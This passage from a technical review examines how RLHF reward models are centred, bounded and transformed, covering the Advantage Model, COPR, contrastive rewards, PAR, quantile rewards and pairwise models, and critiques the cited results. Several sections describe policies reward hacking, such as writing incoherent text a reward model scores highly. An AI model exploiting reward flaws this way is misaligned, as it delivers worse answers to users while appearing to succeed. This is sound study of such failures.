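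Another possible explanation is a poor critic, since PPO's critic had only 100 steps to learn the offsets of many kinds of task. Centring might help less in a longer run, or if the critic were trained for a while before the policy.

Peng and colleagues tested one simpler alternative, normalising the ordinary reward model's scores with a moving average, but PPO was still unstable. This fits the earlier argument that one constant can't correct offsets that differ between prompts. They didn't test the more informative comparison, which would subtract each prompt's own expected value from the ordinary scores.

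The researchers' learning curves for the ordinary reward model also look like reward hacking. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, fell as the reward-model score rose, whereas it stayed stable with the Advantage Model. The researchers attribute this to the differences in task means, but the ordinary model's overconfidence could also have contributed, because a policy gains more reward from the scorer's mistakes when the scorer exaggerates the gaps between answers.

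The experiment supports only the claim that, in one short training run, a scorer with a changed formula and two extra losses led to a somewhat better policy, as judged by GPT-4. Peng and colleagues did not compare the two policies directly or have people judge the answers. They also did not train a scorer with only the bounding losses or only the subtraction. The analysis of the losses suggests, by inference, that the bounding caused most of the improvement, since it changes the gaps, the offsets and the effective strength of the KL penalty.

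### Selective rehearsal

Peng and colleagues added a second technique against forgetting, called selective rehearsal. They picked good answers that the policy could already write before PPO, and kept training the policy to reproduce them.

The initial policy first answers the PPO training prompts. SimCSE, an off-the-shelf network, turns each prompt into an embedding, and a clustering algorithm groups similar prompts, so each cluster roughly corresponds to a skill such as solving algebra problems. The method keeps the answers with the highest Advantage Model scores from each cluster. An extra loss, added to PPO with a weight of 0.01, then makes these answers more probable.

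Selecting answers within a cluster involves comparing answers to different prompts, so prompt offsets affect the selection, though they don't affect the ranking loss. With raw rewards, the method might mostly pick prompts on which every answer scores high. Scores centred on zero would favour answers that beat the alternatives for their own prompt. Peng and colleagues used only the Advantage Model to select answers, so they didn't test this.

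With selective rehearsal added to the Advantage Model, wins on the main set rose from 14.87% to 15.78%, and losses fell from 10.38% to 9.77%. On the retention set, wins rose from 9.70% to 10.30%, and losses fell from 8.44% to 7.95%. All four changes are improvements, but each is under one percentage point and could be noise. The number of clusters made little difference, about 0.05 points of test reward.

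Peng and colleagues did not combine rehearsal with the ordinary reward model, although the policy trained with that model forgot far more. Most of the reduction in forgetting came with the switch to the Advantage Model, before rehearsal was added. They suggest viewing rehearsal as a stronger KL penalty on the most important examples. If the bounding losses also strengthen the penalty, the two techniques may partly have the same effect.

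### COPR: advantages taken straight from a ranking

*COPR* (2024) divides the reward in the same way but has no need to estimate the expected part. COPR stands for Continual Optimal Policy Regularization, a method for teaching a language model new preferences without losing old ones. It writes the reward as

r(x, y) = Adv(x, y) + δ(x),

with δ(x) as the expected reward for the prompt. It then assigns the advantage by a fixed rule. If people have ranked J answers to a prompt, from j = 1 for the worst to j = J for the best, the advantage of the jth answer is

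Adv = (2j − J − 1)/J.

Five ranked answers get advantages of −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Two answers get −0.5 and +0.5, as in the coding example, and the gap of 1 implies that people would prefer the higher-scored answer 73% of the time. The rule preserves the order people chose, but it assigns the same advantages to every ranking of the same length, however often people would choose that order.

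The formula comes from approximating the first stage of reward-model training. If all the scores start near zero, each comparison that an answer wins raises its score by half the learning rate η, and each one it loses lowers the score by the same amount. The jth answer wins j − 1 comparisons and loses J − j, so its score becomes (η/2)(2j − J − 1). Setting η to 2/J gives the rule. In effect, COPR stops training the reward model after one step, before the gaps between scores can grow too wide. The bounding losses use a penalty to limit the same growth.

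COPR trains the policy without a reward model or PPO. For the ranked answers to a prompt, it computes target probabilities proportional to

π_old(y|x) exp(Adv(x, y)/β),

where π_old is the policy before it learns the new task, and trains the new policy to match them. The expected reward δ(x) cancels from these targets, as any prompt offset would. The targets for earlier tasks stay fixed and act as constraints while the policy learns later ones.

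In the experiments, Llama-7B learned three tasks in sequence: answering questions from HH-RLHF, summarising Reddit posts and continuing film reviews in a positive tone. After the third task, COPR averaged 0.774 on preference measures scaled from 0 to 1. Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, averaged 0.758 with replay of old examples. GPT-4 and human assessors also preferred COPR to DPO, but the human assessors started from GPT-4's verdicts and modified them, so their evaluation wasn't independent.

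These results provide little evidence about the effect of the linear advantages. Removing the constraints from earlier tasks lowered COPR's average to 0.700, so those constraints account for much of its performance. The ablation study did not test replacing the linear advantages with scores from a trained reward model.

### Replications and successors

No independent replication of the Advantage Model from 2025 or 2026 has turned up, nor has a direct successor that trains a scorer with the same combination of losses. He, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Focus on the Optimization of the RLHF Algorithm*, use the Advantage Model with selective rehearsal as their main example of a redesigned RLHF system, but report no new experiments with it. They write that this class of methods has little open-source code and few tests, which leaves both the theory and the size of the benefit in dispute.

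Their review also describes a feedback loop in which rehearsal leads the Advantage Model to learn more consistent scoring criteria. The original procedure has no such loop, because the rehearsed answers train only the policy.

Subtracting the expected value is now routine, but developers usually do it in the reinforcement-learning algorithm rather than the scorer, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes. The algorithm can then update the expected value as the policy improves. Peng and colleagues describe no update to the Advantage Model during PPO. If it stays fixed, its scores gradually stop being advantages for the policy in training, and PPO in effect uses them as raw rewards with a different zero point.

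## Scoring an answer against sampled reference answers

To set a zero point for each prompt without training a special scorer, a developer can sample a few reference answers from the supervised model, score them with an ordinary reward model, and compare the score of every later answer with theirs. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, subtract the mean of the reference scores and call the result a contrastive reward. Other methods apply a nonlinear function to the difference or replace it with a rank. Unlike subtraction alone, these steps change which policy is best.

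### Contrastive rewards

Before reinforcement learning starts, the supervised model writes k answers to each training prompt. The experiments used one, three or five. The reward model scores them, and the developer stores their mean. During PPO, a new answer y earns

r(x, y) − mean of r(x, y₁), …, r(x, yₖ),

less the usual KL penalty. All the extra sampling happens in advance, so PPO never has to wait for a group of answers.

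PPO starts from the supervised model, so the stored mean is at first a reasonable estimate of V(x), but it goes out of date as the policy changes. Suppose the reference answers to the coding prompt average 5.5, and the policy improves until its two usual answers, equally likely, score 9 and 8. The expected reward is now 8.5, so the exact advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. The contrastive rewards, which still subtract 5.5, are +3.5 and +2.5, so both answers look better than expected. In the one-parameter example, the update variance would be 18.1 with raw scores, 2.25 with the stored mean and zero with an up-to-date mean. PPO's critic can remove the remaining variance if it learns that the average has risen.

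A fixed reference shows how far the policy has improved. The average contrastive reward on this prompt is now +3, so the reward model scores the policy's answers 3 points higher on average than the supervised model's. The average advantage would still be zero.

The stored mean is the same for every answer to a prompt, so by the invariance argument given earlier, raw and contrastive rewards have the same optimal policy. Any gain must come from how a finite training run proceeds, for example from less noisy updates or an easier target for the critic.

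The implementation did more than subtract, however. Shen and colleagues dropped a common step, division by a running standard deviation, because that deviation kept growing and shrank the rewards. They then multiplied the contrastive reward by

λ = (running mean of the raw reward) / (running mean of the contrastive reward).

Their reason for multiplying by λ was that subtracting from the reward would otherwise act like a lower learning rate. But subtraction doesn't change the gap between two answers' rewards, and multiplying by λ widens it. On the coding and factual prompts, a policy that gives the better answer 90% of the time has a mean raw reward of 3.4 and a mean contrastive reward of 0.4, so λ is 8.5 and a KL penalty applied afterwards is in effect 8.5 times weaker. Adding 100 to every raw score would not change any A/B comparison, but it would raise λ to 258.5. At the start of training,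 the mean contrastive reward, which is the denominator of λ, is close to zero. The comparison with plain PPO may therefore mix the effects of centring and a changed KL penalty.

### The robustness theorem

Shen and colleagues argue that contrastive rewards also protect against an unreliable reward model. Their Theorem 3.1 covers a simplified case in which the reward model outputs only 0 or 1 and there is one reference answer. Let r* be the true quality of the new answer, also 0 or 1. The reward model wrongly passes a bad answer with probability c₀ and wrongly fails a good one with probability c₁. If r and the reference score r_ref are independent given r*, the theorem claims that

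average of (r − r_ref) = (1 − c₀ − c₁) × P(r ≠ r_ref) × (2P(r* = 1) − 1).

They conclude from the first factor that the method penalises prompts on which the reward model is uncertain and resists errors that are equally common everywhere. They say the last factor reduces the weight of difficult prompts.

The formula fails at the first step of training, when the policy and the supervised model are the same and the left side is therefore zero. If 80% of their answers are good and both error rates are 10%, the reward model passes 74% of answers, two independent answers get different scores 38% of the time, and the right side is 0.18. The proof assumes that the two scores agree equally often whether the new answer is good or bad, but here they agree 69% of the time when it is good and 31% when it is bad.

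A correct version is easy to derive if the error rates are the same for both models' answers. Let p be the policy's share of good answers and p₀ the supervised model's. Then

average of (r − r_ref) = (1 − c₀ − c₁)(p − p₀).

The unreliability factor remains after the subtraction, but the raw reward contains it too, since its average is c₀ + (1 − c₀ − c₁)p. In this example, raising p by 0.1 increases the average of either reward by 0.08. The reward model's errors weaken the incentive by the same amount with or without the subtraction, so contrastive rewards add neither a penalty for uncertainty nor any robustness in this setting.

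The claim about difficult prompts is wrong for the same reason, because p₀ doesn't affect what the policy gains by improving. It is also hard to reconcile with the experiments, in which contrastive rewards tended to help most on prompts where the supervised model scored low. Those prompts weren't necessarily the difficult ones, though, because part of a low average score may only be a prompt offset.

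### Results against plain PPO

The main experiments trained Llama 7B on three datasets and tested it on four sets of prompts: the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of HH-RLHF, Reddit posts to summarise, and PKU Safety Alignment, a dialogue dataset with safety labels. GPT-4 compared the answers in both orders. Where its verdict changed with the order, or where it declared a tie, three people voted. The results the paper labels "human" therefore combine GPT-4's consistent verdicts with people's votes on the remaining cases.

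| Test set | GPT-4 alone: wins | Losses | GPT-4 and people: wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 21.7% | 10.7% | 32.4% | 14.7% |
| Helpfulness | 20.6% | 10.8% | figures conflict | figures conflict |
| Summaries | 39.0% | 12.0% | figures conflict | figures conflict |
| PKU safety | 24.7% | 17.6% | 36.7% | 30.6% |

The wins are for contrastive rewards. Two of the mixed results look like errors. For helpfulness, the paper's main comparison gives 58% wins, 7% ties and 35% losses, but its test of different numbers of reference answers gives 48.0% wins and 29.5% losses for the same policies. The main comparison's helpfulness figures also appear as the summarisation result against DPO. The summarisation figures against PPO add up to 103%, and GPT-4's figures for PKU safety add up to 100.6%.

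The 17.7-point lead on harmlessness is probably real, since it is about 2.7 standard errors with roughly 100 prompts. The evidence is weaker on PKU safety, where the 6.1-point lead would be only 1.3 standard errors even with 300 prompts.

Shen and colleagues also used two public reward models to compare the answers, and the size of the effect depended on the reward model. UltraRM-13B ranked the contrastive policy above plain PPO in 54.4% of HH-RLHF comparisons and 51.8% of PKU comparisons. PairRM, trained on the same preference data as UltraRM, did so in 77.2% and 76.3%. In a separate experiment with Mistral-7B, the contrastive policy scored 6.90 and plain PPO 6.88 on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations. The clearest difference was on RED-EVAL, a set of prompts designed to trick a model into dangerous answers. These prompts succeeded 4.3% of the time against the contrastive policy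 and 11.6% against plain PPO.

One reference answer is enough to cancel the prompt offset, as with group means, and more only make the stored mean more precise. The table shows the contrastive policy's lead over PPO in wins minus losses, as judged by GPT-4 and by people, and the percentage of comparisons with PPO that it won when scored by UltraRM.

| Reference answers | Harmlessness: lead | Helpfulness: lead | HH-RLHF: UltraRM | Summaries: UltraRM | PKU: UltraRM |
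|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.7 | 2.9 | 49.2% | 74.0% | 51.4% |
| 3 | 11.7 | 14.7 | 52.4% | 81.0% | 51.4% |
| 5 | 17.7 | 18.5 | 54.4% | 80.0% | 51.8% |

More references seem to have helped on helpfulness and made little difference on PKU safety, though changes of a few points aren't meaningful with about 100 prompts per test. The mixed verdicts on summaries are again ambiguous. If the figures are in the same order as in the other rows, the contrastive policy trails PPO by 3 points with one reference and by 15 with three, but the paper marks both as gains.

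Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) independently tested centring in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They subtracted a reference score for each prompt, with no other change to the reward, and performance on a helpfulness task stayed the same. Their reference was a high percentile of the supervised model's scores instead of the mean, but both are constant for a given prompt, so subtracting either leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They trained for 20,000 steps, which they found was enough for convergence, and policies trained on two rewards with the same optimum should perform about equally well by then. So contrastive rewards may speed up or stabilise a short run, but the evidence that they improve the final policy is weak.

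### The log-sigmoid reward

Wang and colleagues propose a transformation that does change the optimum:

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

where r_ref(x) is the reward-model score of a reference answer. They derive it from a definition. Call an answer good if a person would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref). The aim is a policy that writes what the starting model would write, given that the answer is good. By Bayes' rule, such a policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by the probability that the answer is good. The best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1 multiplies it by exp(u). The two match if u is the logarithm of the probability of being good, which gives the formula above. Other values of β make the selection stricter or looser.

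The slope of u shows how much a small rise in the reward-model score is worth. It is almost 1 far below the reference, 0.5 at the reference and about 0.05 three points above it, so further gains on an already good answer add little to u. Wang and colleagues compare two answers that would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. Training on raw rewards with β = 1 multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 10. With the transformed reward, the factor is 1.01. A person would hardly notice the difference between the two answers if the reference was already good, and a reward model probably can't measure it.

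The choice of reference now affects the result. In the coding example with β = 1, the best policy under raw rewards gives the better answer 73% of the time. Under the log-sigmoid reward, it does so 73% of the time with a reference score of 10, 62% with 5.5 and 52% with 3. The log-sigmoid curve is nearly straight when the reference is too high, so it changes the result very little. If the reference is too low, both answers count as good and earn nearly the same reward, so the policy barely favors the better one.

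Leaving out the reference brings the prompt offset back. Applied directly to the scores, log σ(r) gives the two coding answers almost the same reward, and the best policy prefers the better one only 50.1% of the time. The factual answers, with scores of 1 and 0, have the same gap, but the best policy prefers the better one 59% of the time. How much the policy learns from each prompt therefore depends on an arbitrary constant. When Wang and colleagues tried the log-sigmoid without a reference, it did worse than raw rewards. Centring did not help by itself in their experiments, but it is necessary before a curved transformation.

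For harmlessness, their reference was a canned refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the 85th percentile of the supervised model's scores on the prompt. They sampled 64 answers to each training prompt and trained two networks to predict the mean and standard deviation of the scores, then calculated the percentile by assuming a normal distribution.

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO at many strengths of the KL penalty. At every distance from the starting model, the transformed reward gave a higher win rate than the raw one. The policy trained on it also relied less on two habits that the reward models overvalued, formatting answers as lists and advising users to see a professional. The answers were judged by two other models, a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons and a prompted PaLM 2, but not by people. The larger reward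 model counted a win in helpfulness when an answer beat the 85th percentile. The training reward used the same threshold, which might favour the method, but the results were consistent at other thresholds.

### Combining several rewards

A developer who wants answers to be both helpful and harmless usually trains two reward models and adds their scores. A very high score on one can then make up for a poor score on the other. With the log-sigmoid transformation, the sum is

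log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + log σ(r₂ − r₂,ref),

which is the logarithm of the product of two probabilities. If people judge the two properties independently of each other for a given answer, the product is the probability that the answer is good in both respects.

Suppose one answer would beat the helpfulness and harmlessness references 90% of the time each, while another would beat them 45% and 99% of the time, respectively. The two answers have equal summed raw rewards, 4.39 points above the references. The products of their win probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so with β = 1 the first answer gains 1.8 times as much probability as the second.

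Wang and colleagues tested this with PPO and with best-of-k sampling, which selects the answer with the highest combined reward from up to 191 written by the supervised model. They counted a win only if the answer beat the supervised model's median on both properties. The transformed sum did better in both tests than the best weighted sum of raw rewards. Best-of-k involves no training, so a steadier critic or less noise can't explain the improvement there. Reward hacking is also mild when answers come straight from the supervised model, so the most likely cause is the stricter way of combining the scores.

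The independence assumption is only approximate. A refusal can be harmless for the same reason that it is unhelpful, and a rater who dislikes an answer's tone may score it lower on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Bounded preference rewards

The log-sigmoid has a ceiling of zero but no floor. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the probability itself. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), averages it over M reference answers from the starting model:

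reward = (1/M) × sum of σ(r(x, y) − r(x, yₘ))

The result, between 0 and 1, is the share of comparisons with the reference answers that the answer would win according to the reward model. The table compares the slopes for a single reference answer.

| Score minus reference | Raw reward | Log-sigmoid | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| +3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

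The log-sigmoid and PAR curves both flatten out for very good answers. For very bad ones, the log-sigmoid keeps pushing the policy to improve, while PAR nearly stops. PAR's slope is steepest for answers close to the references, so it suits a policy that starts there.

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and compared the final policies with the supervised model, using DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The win rates are adjusted for answer length, and MT-Bench scores range from 0 to 10.

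| Reward used in PPO | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Minus running mean, divided by running standard deviation | 0.0% | 1.51 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Plain PPO had a win rate of only 0.1% because the policy had learned to write incoherent or irrelevant text that the reward model scored highly. The KL coefficient was only 0.005, and in a separate test with raw rewards, raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate. The first comparison to make would therefore be with plain PPO at a well-chosen KL penalty.

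Rescaling rewards by their running minimum and maximum uses no reference answers. It applies the same linear formula to every prompt, apart from drift in the running values, so it doesn't correct prompt offsets. If scores range over 20 points, it divides them all by 20, which has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying β by 20. It still recovered most of what plain PPO had lost, so shrinking the rewards relative to the KL penalty probably accounts for a large part of PAR's gain as well.

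It doesn't account for all the results. In a second pass through the data, the policy trained with minimum–maximum rescaling got worse, while the PAR policy didn't. PAR worked about as well with one reference as with ten, and far better than σ(r) with no reference.

Fu and colleagues suggest that bounded rewards help mainly by steadying the critic. They prove that the variance of the summed rewards is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount that PPO applies to later rewards. With their setting of γ = 0.999, this limit is one million, which is too high to explain any benefit in practice. A much lower limit supports their suggestion better. Apart from the KL terms, each answer earns one reward between 0 and 1, so the variance of that reward can't exceed 0.25.

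Changing the algorithm gives better evidence. On HH-RLHF with Gemma2-2B, training with plain rewards collapsed under A2C, which also trains a critic, and the win rate fell to 40%, compared with about 74% for PAR. Under GRPO, which has no critic, PAR's effect was smaller and not always positive. Llama3.1-8B's final win rate was about 62% with PAR and 52% without it, while Qwen3-4B's was 81% with PAR and 84% without it. This fits the critic explanation, but it also fits the KL explanation, because GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which cancels most of the shrinkage.

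Another reason to bound the reward is that, beyond a certain lead over the references, higher scores indicate little about quality. Fu and colleagues compared the reward model's predicted preference for the policy's answers over the references with the win rates that DeepSeek-V3 reported. The two agreed fairly well up to a predicted preference of about 80%, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points, and then diverged. PAR gives the policy less and less reason to pursue scores beyond that point.

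Two of the paper's authors judged 200 pairs of answers from PAR training on HH-RLHF. They preferred the policy to the supervised model 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%, and agreed with each other on 78% of the pairs. These results support the automatic judge but don't compare PAR with raw rewards, because the pairs included no answers from the plain policy. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that PAR has a limited effect on the best checkpoint of a run. Its main advantage is that the policy stays good for longer, so stopping training a little late does less harm.

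### Quantile rewards

A scoring method can also keep only an answer's rank among the references. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) defines the quantile reward of an answer y as the probability that a reference answer to the same prompt scores no higher than y. An answer that ties or beats 9 of 10 sampled references gets 0.9.

Their motive was to train on single answers without PPO. For the optimal policy π* under a KL penalty, every answer satisfies

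β log[π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] = R(x, y) − β log Z(x),

so one could train the policy by ordinary regression to make the left side equal the right. The term β log Z(x) is the "soft" expected value that Rafailov and colleagues subtract. DPO avoids it by comparing two answers, which cancels it. Estimating it from samples is hopeless in general because rare, very high scores dominate Z. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that for normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1, a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

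Quantiles remove the problem. Whatever the reward model's scores look like, the quantile rewards of the starting model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, provided exact ties are rare. Z then has the same known value for every prompt:

Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

With β = 0.1, the amount to subtract is 0.77. An answer that beats every reference has a target of 1 − 0.77 = 0.23, so the policy should make it about 10 times as likely as the starting model does. A median answer has a target of −0.27, so it should become about one-fifteenth as likely. The optimal policy behaves roughly like writing 1/β + 1 answers, here 11, and keeping the best.

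Adding a prompt offset to the scores or stretching them doesn't change their ranks, so quantile rewards lose information about how far apart two answers are. Two answers with scores of 6 and 5 get the same quantile rewards as two with 6 and 5.9 if no reference answer scores between 5 and 6, although the first gap implies a much clearer preference. Matrenok and colleagues present their method as a way to use absolute rewards. The reward model they used, ArmoRM, did learn from absolute ratings, but the quantile step discards the overall level of each prompt's scores, so the rewards run from 0 to 1 whether the reference answers are excellent or terrible.

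The experiments compare the method, QRPO, with DPO and two related methods, SimPO and REBEL. SimPO adjusts for answer length, and REBEL fits the difference between two reward scores instead of a preference label. Each method had a tuning budget of 225 trained models. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after training on two datasets, Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback.

| Model and data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
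|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

QRPO outperformed the alternatives on Llama and matched the best of them on Mistral. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests that a solution passes, QRPO scored 32.7% and DPO 30.2%. These results don't isolate the effect of the quantile step, because QRPO also differs from the other methods in learning from one answer at a time. They also don't include PPO or GRPO, so they provide little evidence about whether quantiles would improve on raw rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning.

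The number of references needed depends on where the training answers come from. When the starting model wrote the answers, performance rose steadily with more references. When a stronger model wrote them, one to three references were enough, because its answers outscored nearly all the references. The Magpie-Air results used one reference per prompt, so the quantile reward was 1 if the training answer scored at least as high as the reference and 0 otherwise. This reward worked even though it is a cruder signal than the raw score difference.

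### Reading two answers together

All these methods score each answer separately and then compare the scores. A pairwise model instead reads both answers at once and predicts how much better one is than the other. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF*, argue that people find it easier to compare two answers than to rate one, and that the same might be true of a model, since it can check one text against the other.

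Their difference model is a language model whose input contains the prompt and both answers and whose output is one number, f(x, y₁, y₂). A positive number favours the first answer. Training uses the same logistic loss on human choices as an ordinary reward model, with f in place of the difference between two scores. Two penalties make the output behave like a difference. The first is f(x, y, y)², because an answer is no better than itself. The second is

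[f(x, y₁, y₂) + f(x, y₂, y₁)]²,

because swapping the answers should reverse the sign. Ordinary score differences satisfy both rules automatically.

A pairwise preference model doesn't score answers individually, so no prompt offset can arise. It can also represent circular preferences, which single scores can't. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the model can predict each choice separately, but no three scores would reproduce all of them. Using such a model as a reward in PPO would again require a reference answer, and the reward would be f(x, y, y_ref). With circular preferences, changing the reference could then reverse the ranking of two answers, which can't happen when their single scores are measured against the same reference. Ranking eight answers takes 8 forward passes with an ordinary reward model and 28 with a pairwise one, or 56 if it processes each pair in both orders.

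Reward Difference Optimization uses the predictions in a more limited way. It trains the policy on a fixed set of answer pairs with an existing method such as DPO, and multiplies the loss for each pair by

(predicted difference)^α, with α between 0 and 1.

With α = 1, a pair with a difference of 4 counts 40 times as much as a pair with a difference of 0.1. With α = 0.5, it counts about 6 times as much. With α = 0, all pairs count equally, as in ordinary DPO.

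Wang, Zhang and colleagues first tested the weighting with score differences from an ordinary reward model. They trained Alpaca-7B with DPO on HH-RLHF data, and a separate reward model scored its answers −1.010 on average without the weights and −0.961 with α = 0.5. A gap of 0.05 corresponds to the weighted policy's answers being preferred only about 51% of the time. On Reddit summaries the average rose from 3.03 to 3.46, a preference of roughly 61%, but the same reward model had supplied the weights and measured the gain.

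For the human evaluation, three computer science graduate students compared answers to 300 test prompts from HH-RLHF. They saw the answers in random order without knowing which method had produced them, and judged helpfulness and general quality, with ties allowed. A majority vote decided each comparison. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that the human verdicts, like the automatic ones, supported their method. The design is cleaner than the contrastive-reward study's because people, not GPT-4, judged every pair. With 300 prompts and few ties, however, a lead of less than about 11 points could be chance. The evaluation also doesn't test whether a larger predicted difference goes with a stronger human preference, because the students judged the policies' answers.

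## Comparing scores across prompts and kinds of task

Scoring an answer against references for its own prompt removes the prompt offset, along with any information about which prompts tend to get better answers. Whether this matters depends on how a developer uses the scores. The table shows several uses, based on the earlier example in which two coding answers scored 6 and 5 and two factual answers scored 1 and 0.

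| Use of the scores | Does a prompt offset matter? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking two answers to one prompt | No | 6 beats 5 by as much as 106 beats 105 |
| Picking the best of n answers to one prompt | No | The better code wins whatever number both scores gain |
| Comparing two policies on identical prompts | No | The offset raises both averages equally |
| Sending each prompt to the language model with the highest expected reward | No | Every model's score on that prompt contains the same offset |
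| Comparing two policies on different prompts | Yes | The policy with more coding prompts looks better |
| Keeping the top half of a mixed dataset | Yes | Both coding answers stay and both factual ones go |
| Accepting every answer above a fixed threshold | Yes | A threshold of 3 accepts the worse code and rejects the better factual answer |
| Sending prompts with a low expected reward to a more expensive model | Yes | With the same threshold, the factual question goes to the expensive model |

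Modrzejewski and Radzikowski give a similar list, without the two kinds of routing. A router that sends a prompt to the expensive model whenever the cheap model's expected reward is low compares different prompts, unlike the routing method of Hasanaliyev and colleagues. It would pay for the expensive model on questions that the cheap model answers well if their offset is low. It could avoid this by estimating how much better the expensive model would score on the same prompt.

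Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how much the choice of prompts affects a ranking of policies by randomly assigning each of five small language models to one of four groups of prompts, 20 times. The ranking by mean raw score differed from the ranking on the full set of prompts in 0 to 12 of the 20 assignments, depending on the reward model. Subtracting each prompt's mean score did not clearly bring the rankings closer to those of a large language model acting as judge.

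Whether to remove an offset before filtering a mixed dataset depends on its cause. The higher average score for coding answers may be an artefact of the prompt's format or the type of task, or the answers may really be better. A/B comparisons can't distinguish these causes, and the same reward model can have offsets of both kinds.

### Prompt-template bias

An offset that depends only on the prompt can't change which of two answers to that prompt scores higher. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a reward model may attach the offset to the format of the answers instead. Suppose that in the training data every request for an academic paper comes with two academic papers, and every request for a brief comes with two briefs. A bonus for requesting an academic paper and a bonus for academic style then fit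 the data equally well. If the reward model learns the bonus for style and the policy later answers a request for a brief with an academic paper, the paper may outscore a proper brief. Reinforcement learning would then teach the policy to write academic papers whatever the user asked for.

Their method, Prompt Bias Calibration (PBC), adds a linear layer that reads the reward model's internal state at the last token of the prompt and outputs a number C. Training adds this penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss:

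η [(r(x, y_w) − C)² + (r(x, y_l) − C)²], with η = 0.05

The penalty trains C to approximate the mean score of the answers to the prompt. PPO trains the policy on r(x, y) − C.

The formula implies two limits on this method that Wang, Shi and colleagues don't discuss. First, the network reads from left to right, so C depends only on the prompt, and subtracting it can't reorder the answers to that prompt. Any change in the order must come from training the scorer with the penalty. Second, if C exactly equals the midpoint of the two scores, the penalty equals η/2 times the squared gap between them. It then narrows the gaps without constraining the offset, much as the Advantage Model's bounding losses do. For a pair on which people always agree, the gap would stop growing at 2.1, which corresponds to an 89% preference.

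The test for this bias used a dataset of 50,000 prompts and answers in 20 formats. A reward model based on Llama-2-7B gave technical articles much higher scores than other formats, and PBC brought the means closer together. In one example, where the prompt asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, the ordinary model scored a technical article slightly above an advertisement, at −3.01 and −3.15, while the PBC model put the advertisement first by 1.57 points. In another, where the prompt asked for a journal entry about stargazing, the ordinary model already ranked the technical article last of five formats, and PBC moved it up to third.

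The table gives the broader results. The first four rows show how often the reward model ranked two answers correctly, and the rest show how a policy performed after PPO. The last column adds a correction for reward models' tendency to favour long answers.

| Test | Ordinary reward model | PBC | PBC with length correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 89.66 | 73.97 | 88.24 |
| Difficult chat | 41.89 | 34.43 | 45.39 |
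| Safety | 31.34 | 34.40 | 28.69 |
| Reasoning | 52.16 | 55.35 | 51.30 |
| MT-Bench, conversation | 3.09 | 2.98 | 3.67 |
| MMLU, knowledge | 43.82 | 43.84 | 45.94 |
| DROP, reading and arithmetic | 29.53 | 31.61 | 31.57 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, reasoning | 31.65 | 30.99 | 32.04 |
| TruthfulQA | 36.57 | 38.50 | 38.75 |

PBC alone lowered the reward model's accuracy on chat by almost 16 points, and the policy trained with it did slightly worse in conversation. Wang, Shi and colleagues acknowledge the loss of accuracy as a limitation. The clearest gains came from the combined method, so they can't be attributed to removing the offset. None of these benchmarks directly measures the original problem, which was whether the policy writes in the format the user requested.

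A correction can change the order of two answers only if it depends on the answers themselves. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usual score of answers of similar length and subtracts it. If a long answer scores 6 and a short one 5, while long answers average 4 and short ones 2.5, the corrected scores are 2 and 2.5, so the short answer now ranks higher. This correction raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. It assumes that true quality does not, on average, depend on length, so where longer answers really are better, it removes that difference in quality from the scores too.

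### Keeping the best answers in a mixed pool

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether offsets carry useful information. Their protocol pools answers to many prompts, keeps a fixed fraction with the highest scores, and measures the quality of the kept answers with separate labels, such as human ratings.

The main pool came from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated the helpfulness of each answer from 0 to 4. The pool contained four answers to each of 378 prompts, so the top 30% was 454 answers. Six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored the pool. The researchers then repeated the selection after reference centring, which subtracts from each answer's score the mean score of twelve separately sampled answers to the same prompt. Two small language models each wrote six of these reference answers.

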